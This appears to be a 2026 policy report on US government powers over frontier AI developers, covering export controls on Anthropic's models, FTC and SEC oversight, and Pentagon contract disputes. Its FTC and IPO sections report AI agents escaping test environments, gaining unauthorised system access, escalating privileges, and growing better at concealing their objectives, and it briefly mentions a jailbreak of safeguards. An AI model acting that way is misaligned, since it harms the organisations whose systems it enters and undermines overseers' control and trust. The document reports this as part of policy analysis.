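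Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic says CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is awkward for Kessler, who had named CAISI as the source of such risk assessments.

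These tests greatly weaken Amazon's report as evidence of a special danger, but they do not fully resolve the government's wider concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using an exceptionally powerful hacking tool. Officials who had just learned of one way past those safeguards could reasonably want time to look for others. Their decision to act three days after the launch is harder to justify, because Anthropic says it had worked with the US government in the preceding weeks to test the same safeguards.

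The shutdown also took the models away from people defending computer systems. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected for this reason. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, attackers could meanwhile have used a competitor's model to do what Amazon had described.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic negotiated with the government daily. Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026).

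On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of more than 100 trusted US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

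A third letter on 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic and Lutnick both confirmed the withdrawal that day, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

The withdrawal came with conditions. According to Baran, who quotes the third letter, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these terms or if circumstances changed.

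Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. It would give government testers expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would promptly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share its threat reports before publishing them. It also promised staff and a large amount of computing power for joint research, and support for a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so it is hard to say how much the letter added.

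Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. A technique that only reproduces what weaker models can already do would score low on the first.

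### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for that concern in the models' reported hacking abilities, but its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using those grounds to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

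Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines a more basic difficulty, which is that using Fable may not count as an export. An ordinary export sends an item out of the country. The regulations also cover a "deemed export", in which someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person, and treat it as a shipment to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the model weights would probably count. But a normal Fable user sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, without ever receiving the model's weights, source code or design.

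BIS's earlier statements do not help Commerce. Its old advice on cloud computing also covers remote access to software, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, the agency said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

Commerce could reply that foreign developers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for a computer to run. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of slow, difficult reconstruction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation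 should make giving access to a model one.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a different argument for the government. Each answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop some other controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But the argument fits the June letter badly, because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any item that their answers would help someone build.

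Lawyers disagreed about how weak the government's position was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear, while the Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot exchange as a release of technology. The sceptics have the better argument for ordinary users. The pending Remote Access Security Act and BIS's decision that November to keep most of its cloud advice both support their view.

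The government's case is strongest for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, and that part of the order could also harm a developer most. A company can survive for a while without foreign customers, but it may struggle to build its next model if some of its researchers cannot legally work on the current one. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* suggests that a government willing to block a model for its hacking abilities could also prohibit other hazardous activities, such as fully automating AI development. Export law would be an awkward basis for that, since a company can automate its research without transferring anything to a foreigner.

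### A lawsuit without a ruling

The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences. Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter does not need their approval and that this one had not gone through interagency review. Committee members from both parties questioned his agency's approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies rather than fund more enforcement.

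Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already challenged the procedure on 18 June. In their letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they pointed out that section 4817 requires interagency consultation and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology for control. They asked whether Commerce had done this and, if not, why it thought it could skip the process. They also asked whether other models had the same capabilities, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem first.

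Legion LegalTech, a start-up with employees in Canada, had built its litigation software on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, eleven days after the shutdown. Legion argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which a separate statute on emergency economic powers protects from government control.

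Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on any of these arguments. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers says the real issue was whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Brief orders tend to escape judicial review because a claimant needs time to prepare a case, and if the government withdraws the order, a court has little left to stop.

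The government can invoke national security and still lose in court. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, a federal judge ruled in August that the government had acted unlawfully, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But anyone challenging a future order to hold back a model would probably also have to overcome the 2018 act's limits on court review.

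### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had taken a gentler approach in his order of 2 June, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

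The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether its unreleased model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

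Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Axios reports that David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, secured the clause because he feared licensing would entrench the largest developers. But section 5 leaves all existing agency powers intact. Lutnick's letter ten days later used one of those powers, so it was consistent with the order's wording even though it imposed the kind of requirement that section 3 does not authorise.

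Officials finished the framework by early August and discussed it with more than a dozen companies at the White House on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that officials told the companies that open-weight models, which anyone can download, would be exempt. The exemption favours cheap models and their users, but it is hard to defend on security grounds once open models become capable enough. Testing before release matters more for open models because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, whereas the government can order a company to switch off a closed model, as it did in June.

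The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its release. Large developers had seen it, but most open-source developers had not. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this favours established companies, the outcome Sacks had wanted to avoid.

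In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the design itself for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes, and for having no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, assess the tests and that the government's standards institute publish the criteria.

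The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the text, or whether participating developers could also share their models with foreign governments.

### How voluntary is the voluntary framework?

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 suggests that the system was already operating before the framework existed. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented on Mythos 5, OpenAI released the model only to a short list of government-approved partners. It had shown officials the model first and limited the launch at their request. According to Mayer Brown, the company called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks. Axios reports that OpenAI described the government's reviews as unsustainable.

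The government had not publicly ordered OpenAI to do this, and Trump's order explicitly made cooperation optional. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models for two weeks. Kessler openly made the connection in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process.

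Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the result as a system of soft compliance. In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Even if the June letter was unlawful, the government probably gets most of the practical benefits of a licensing law, as long as developers believe it would send another letter. A developer that defied such a letter would risk criminal penalties while it waited for a court to rule in its favor. One that obeyed and sued would lose customers in the meantime, and the government might withdraw the order before a judge could rule. Giving officials 30 days with a new model is less damaging to a developer than either option.

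The arrangement is fragile for the same reason. Companies have no published standard to meet and officials have no duty to treat competitors alike, so the administration could change its mind and end the testing, or turn it against a company it no longer favours. Some of the June letter's sharpest critics want more government oversight. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose author supports pre-release review, calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government resorted to such blunt tools because it lacks a trusted process for evaluating models, with remedies proportionate to the problem. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

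### The cryptography request

In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects private communications and payments. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

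In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. By these accounts, the NSA made a request without a licence requirement behind it, and the companies appear to have complied only in part. The request concerned research inside the companies rather than the release of a product, and the June letter had affected such research only through Anthropic's foreign employees.

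## How far do the existing powers of US consumer and financial regulators reach?

Export law covers an AI model only when a foreigner might obtain it. Two civilian agencies have powers over how developers treat people in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the rules on what companies tell investors. Neither agency's founding statutes mention AI, but by October 2026 both were dealing with frontier developers.

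### Unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. As LawAI points out, the FTC can therefore act before anyone suffers harm. It can also pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive people.

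The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of recovering consumers' money through the courts. The FTC's strength lies in its settlement orders, which commonly last twenty years. A company that breaks one can be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

LawAI saw the FTC's work on data security as a precedent for regulating AI. The agency argued in a series of cases that careless handling of customers' data was unfair, although no statute set out general security standards. Nearly all the companies settled, and most agreed to adopt particular security practices and undergo outside audits. The FTC could make a similar argument against a developer that released a model without following accepted safety practices. LawAI thought such settlements could work as a stopgap licensing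 system if courts accepted the argument.

In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do. An order to make a frontier model "reasonably safe" would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because engineers agree much less about how to make a model safe than about how to protect a database.

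### Orders to delete models

The FTC's harshest remedy for a developer is an order to delete a model. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled customers about its facial recognition feature and used their pictures to develop it. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms built with those pictures, as well as pictures from closed accounts. A year later, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar term after its app for children collected data without parents' consent.

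The reasoning is that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. Engineers cannot reliably remove one person's data from a trained model, so the only sure way to comply is to delete the model and train another. This is a nuisance for the developer of a small facial recognition system, but a frontier developer could lose its main product and have to repeat a very expensive training run. Even a modest chance of such an order would therefore give the FTC great bargaining power.

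The FTC has not made a frontier developer delete a model. The earlier cases also depended on how companies had obtained their data. LawAI suggests that settlements might cover models built in violation of Section 5 more generally, including through poor safety practices, but this would extend the remedy well beyond its original purpose.

### Robot lawyers and companion chatbots

Until 2026 the FTC's AI cases mostly concerned small companies and exaggerated advertising. In September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's, agreed to pay $193,000. Three other businesses allegedly promised customers that AI would help them earn easy income from online shops. The fifth, Rytr, sold a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment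 advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not.

These cases showed that ordinary fraud law covers claims about AI. None of them concerned the design or release of a frontier model, and LawAI saw little sign in 2024 that the FTC wanted a wider role in AI safety.

The FTC can also investigate an industry without accusing anyone. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer detailed questions, including ones about confidential business matters. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested for harm to children and teenagers, enforced age limits and made money from keeping users engaged.

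A company can face penalties for ignoring a 6(b) order, but the order does not require it to change its chatbot. The studies can also be slow. An earlier one, on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, took a year to produce a staff report.

### The 2026 investigation

The FTC scrutinised frontier developers more directly in the summer of 2026. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others over possible risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Both developers had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, which evaluates frontier models, and that it began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue.

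News of the investigation broke a day after technology executives signed the White House's voluntary accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The two are connected because a company that publicly promises customers a safeguard and then fails to provide it may have deceived them under Section 5.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena it uses to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, were for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi 2026: *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It had also sent demands to individuals at other AI companies, but would not name them (Curi 2026: *The FTC is demanding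 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The request for marketing material suggests that deception would be easier to prove than unfairness. When an agent breaks into another company's servers during a test, the developer's own customers may suffer no injury, which would make unfairness harder to prove. A false claim that the developer keeps its test models securely contained would fit the statute much better. But a deception case depends largely on what the developer has promised, so a developer can reduce its exposure by promising less.

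Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It also warned that it would probably continue to attract disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the demand for testimony appears to confirm this. The evidence for disproportionate scrutiny is mixed, because OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena and the FTC plans to send more. Still, the FTC is close to the White House. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force. In October the Force announced that AI companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents.

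### What shareholders must be told

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. SEC staff check whether the company's disclosures meet the rules, not whether its products are safe. The company has to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

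When an AI company goes public, people who buy its shares can sue over a false statement or material omission in its filing without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. The legal protection for forecasts by established public companies does not cover a first sale of shares. Once listed, the company must publish quarterly and annual reports and disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. These duties cover AI safety only where a safety problem matters to investors.

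Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft S-1. It published the filing on 26 October. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and that day Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, an offering worth about $81 billion.

The risk factors section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In it, Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic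 said it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Some of the most useful disclosures concern internal deployment, which outsiders can rarely observe. Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of their successors. The company adds that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure their alignment.

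Mowshowitz (2026) was less impressed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary business problems and played down what it would sacrifice for safety. In his reading, Anthropic also presented AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and warned that without it the company would lose to competitors. The length of the risk section does not refute him, because lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. A warning helps defeat a later claim that the company hid something.

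A deeper objection to relying on securities law is that it protects investors, not everyone whom frontier AI might harm. The State of AI, a commentary site, observed that risk factors exist to warn investors that they might lose money, and that the law has no settled language for warning them that a product might kill them. The site expected Anthropic to describe catastrophic risk in more familiar terms. Anthropic instead named the risk openly, perhaps partly because its own researchers had already discussed it in public and would have contradicted a milder filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about risks to people other than investors, and calls for a second prospectus for the public.

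A company can also disclose a risk without reducing it. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures, and once it has disclosed this, it can lawfully let it happen. Shareholders could sue if it concealed a serious incident and the share price fell when the news came out, but this gives it a stronger reason to be honest about accidents than to prevent them. OpenAI had also filed a confidential draft by June, according to PitchBook (2026), but the public can't read it until the company releases it.

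### How much stretching judges allow

For forty years, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) made it easier for agencies to apply old statutes to new problems. If a statute was ambiguous, judges accepted any reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright*. Judges may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and they must respect a statute that clearly gives the agency discretion.

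*Loper Bright* matters less to the FTC than to agencies that govern mainly by issuing rules. Congress wrote the three-part test for unfairness, and the FTC usually applies it to one company at a time, with judges already reviewing the result. The decision would limit the FTC more if the agency announced a novel reading of the test, such as that training any sufficiently powerful model without a safety audit is unfair.

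Such a reading would also face a challenge under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* when it rejected a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal under a little-used part of a 1970 statute. It counted against the agency that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar schemes. A judge would see a frontier AI licensing system built on Section 5 in much the same way, especially while bills to create one are pending in Congress. An ordinary lawsuit over one developer's false claims would not raise the issue.

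LawAI's 2024 survey was a fairly good guide to what officials would try within these limits. It ranked eleven groups of powers by likely usefulness. The Defense Production Act and export controls came first, followed by emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the FTC's consumer protection powers. Officials have used the first two on frontier developers. They got only as far as proposing a rule under the emergency powers, which would have made cloud companies verify their foreign customers. LawAI thought the FTC was somewhat likely to help track the creation of models and unlikely to license them, which matches the agency's record so far. Officials have made no visible use of powers lower on the list, such as a 1934 provision for seizing communications equipment in an emergency.

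### Using the same discretion to loosen rules

In December 2025 the FTC reopened and cancelled its order barring Rytr, the company with the review-writing tool, from selling any service for generating reviews. Ferguson had dissented from the original case as a commissioner, and the administration had told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to revisit orders that burdened AI innovation. The FTC said its complaint had failed to show a violation of Section 5, reasoning that a tool is not unlawful merely because someone could misuse it.

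The FTC's order against Rytr lasted about a year and affected one small company, but the reasoning for ending it applies more widely. LawAI's argument that the FTC could hold a developer responsible for foreseeable misuse relied on the same theory as the order, that supplying the means of deception can itself break the law. A future commission could revive that theory, though a developer's lawyers would cite the Rytr decision against the agency.

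President Trump had signed a much broader order eleven days earlier. It directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws (National Law Review, *Trump Signs Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, 2025). It also made some federal broadband money depend on a state's AI laws (AGORA, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). Trump told the FTC to explain when a state law that requires changes to a model's truthful answers would force developers to deceive consumers. Such a law would conflict with Section 5, so a power meant to restrain companies would protect them from the states.

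The results have been modest so far. A federal proposal reported in July 2026 singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). In August the Justice Department backed xAI's lawsuit against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). On 4 September the judge refused to block the ban because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge therefore did not need to decide whether the ban violated free speech. xAI has appealed.

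States have meanwhile kept legislating on the most capable models. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, because only Congress, a court or an agency with authority from Congress can do so. After *Loper Bright*, judges need not accept the FTC's view that Section 5 overrides state laws.

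## Do government contracts set the rules for AI companies?

The US government also buys AI, and a customer can set conditions that a regulator would struggle to impose. Long-standing procurement laws let agencies decide what they buy and on what terms. Since 2025, officials have used contracts to influence what chatbots say, how suppliers handle government data, and which military uses developers may forbid for their models.

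### How a purchasing condition spreads

Most conditions start as standard clauses that a central office drafts and agencies copy into their contracts. Any company that wants the business has to accept them. A supplier that knowingly lies about complying can lose the contract, and the government can also sue under the False Claims Act for three times the government's losses.

Many clauses also "flow down", meaning that the main contractor must include the same terms in its subcontracts. A clause can therefore bind a developer that has never signed a contract with the government. Frontier AI developers often sell through other companies. For example, the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, has used Anthropic's Claude models through partners' platforms.

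A contract condition can also affect ordinary users if the supplier finds it cheaper to change one product for everyone than to maintain two. Frontier developers have less reason to do this than most manufacturers, since they can train one expensive model and then adapt it for different customers. Since March 2025, Anthropic has supplied a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department, describes how the versions differ. The public version has safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene to stop it, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. A clause about filters or permitted uses may therefore never affect the public version, but a clause about how a developer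 trains the underlying model would be harder to confine to government customers.

The government's bargaining power also depends on how much money is at stake, and its direct purchases are small. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. Anthropic's agreement with the Department, signed a month earlier, was worth up to $200 million over two years, a small fraction of its $81 billion share offering in 2026.

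Indirect business is worth far more than the direct agreement. Anthropic told the court that losing its work with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company had good reason to stress the harm, but the government did not rebut the estimate. Even $2 billion would be twenty times what the agreement could pay in an average year. Most of the government's influence seems to come from private companies that buy AI and want to keep their own federal contracts.

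### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, that told agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the AI behind chatbots) that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not favour what the order calls dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion, and its developer should not deliberately build in partisan judgements that the user has not asked for and cannot readily see.

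The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, 120 days to issue guidance. The office published it on 11 December, three weeks late, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Contracts for LLMs must now require compliance with both principles. If a supplier fails to correct a breach and the agency ends the contract, the supplier pays for removing its model.

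Suppliers comply largely by providing documents. An agency normally asks for the company's acceptable use policy, a summary of how it trained and tested the model, user instructions and a way for users to report bad answers. Frontier developers already published much of this, so the government's guidance probably changed their paperwork more than their models.

The order still shows why officials find contracts attractive. A law requiring private developers to make their chatbots ideologically neutral would face a serious free speech challenge, but the government has much more freedom as a customer to specify what it wants to buy.

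### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. On 19 October 2026 it put into effect a clause for LLMs, GSAR 552.239-7001, after taking comments on a first draft until 3 April and then on a revised one. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that GSA issued it as a class deviation, an authorised departure from the usual purchasing regulations, so it could apply before the formal rulemaking that is to follow. GSA planned to add the clause in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of such contracts.

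The clause covers chatbots, AI agents, document tools and similar products if an LLM is a material feature and the product receives or produces government data. It does not apply if a contractor uses an LLM only in its internal systems, or if the government neither needs nor uses the product's LLM features.

Contractors must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data. They must make their best efforts to check these subcontractors and keep evidence that they did. A contractor that materially violates the clause has 72 hours to notify the government official in charge of the contract.

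The clause also takes precedence over a supplier's policies and terms of service, including terms that users accept by clicking a button. Developers normally list forbidden uses in these documents, but they cannot enforce a policy against the government if it conflicts with the clause.

GSA changed several definitions between the proposed and final versions, partly in suppliers' favour. It widened "background data" to include proprietary content and reference material that a company had before the contract or developed separately. It also narrowed "data outputs" to exclude technical information that the system generates about itself. A new term, "government usage context", favours the government. It covers records that reveal how the government works, such as logs of model use that would let someone infer an agency's priorities.

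GSA also changed who and what the clause covers. It deleted separate definitions for LLM developers, service providers, integrators and operators, and added a broad definition of "subcontractor" that includes any supplier handling government data under the contract. It distinguished open-weight models from fully open ones, whose training code and data are public too. For fully open models, contractors do not have to pass down the requirements about foreign origin and control.

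GSA wrote the clause mainly to protect government data. The 72-hour reporting duty covers violations of the clause, so a developer would not have to report a model's escape from a test environment unless the escape also violated the clause.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

The Department of War used contracts more forcefully, to try to remove a developer's restrictions. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was looser than its public one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and strike a target by itself.

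In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law offered too little protection.

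On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Department contract for AI services. Other model developers accepted that standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

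The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. GSA and the government's personnel office began cutting off access to Claude that day. On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk.

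Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers national security systems, and section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 act, covers federal purchases of information technology more generally. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

### The ruling for Anthropic

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's instruction and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

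According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Congress passed section 3252 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks. The statute addresses the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that it covers covert attacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

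The Department's evidence was also thin. Its whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, dated the next business day after Hegseth announced his decision. Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version, but the Department tests each version and decides when to install it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

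Lin also found procedural failures. The Department's regulations called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, not by Michael, and nothing in the record showed that officials had considered milder measures. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

On the constitutional claims, Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them publicly, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She left the Department free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier through ordinary procurement, which Amodei had offered to help it do.

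### The ruling for the Department

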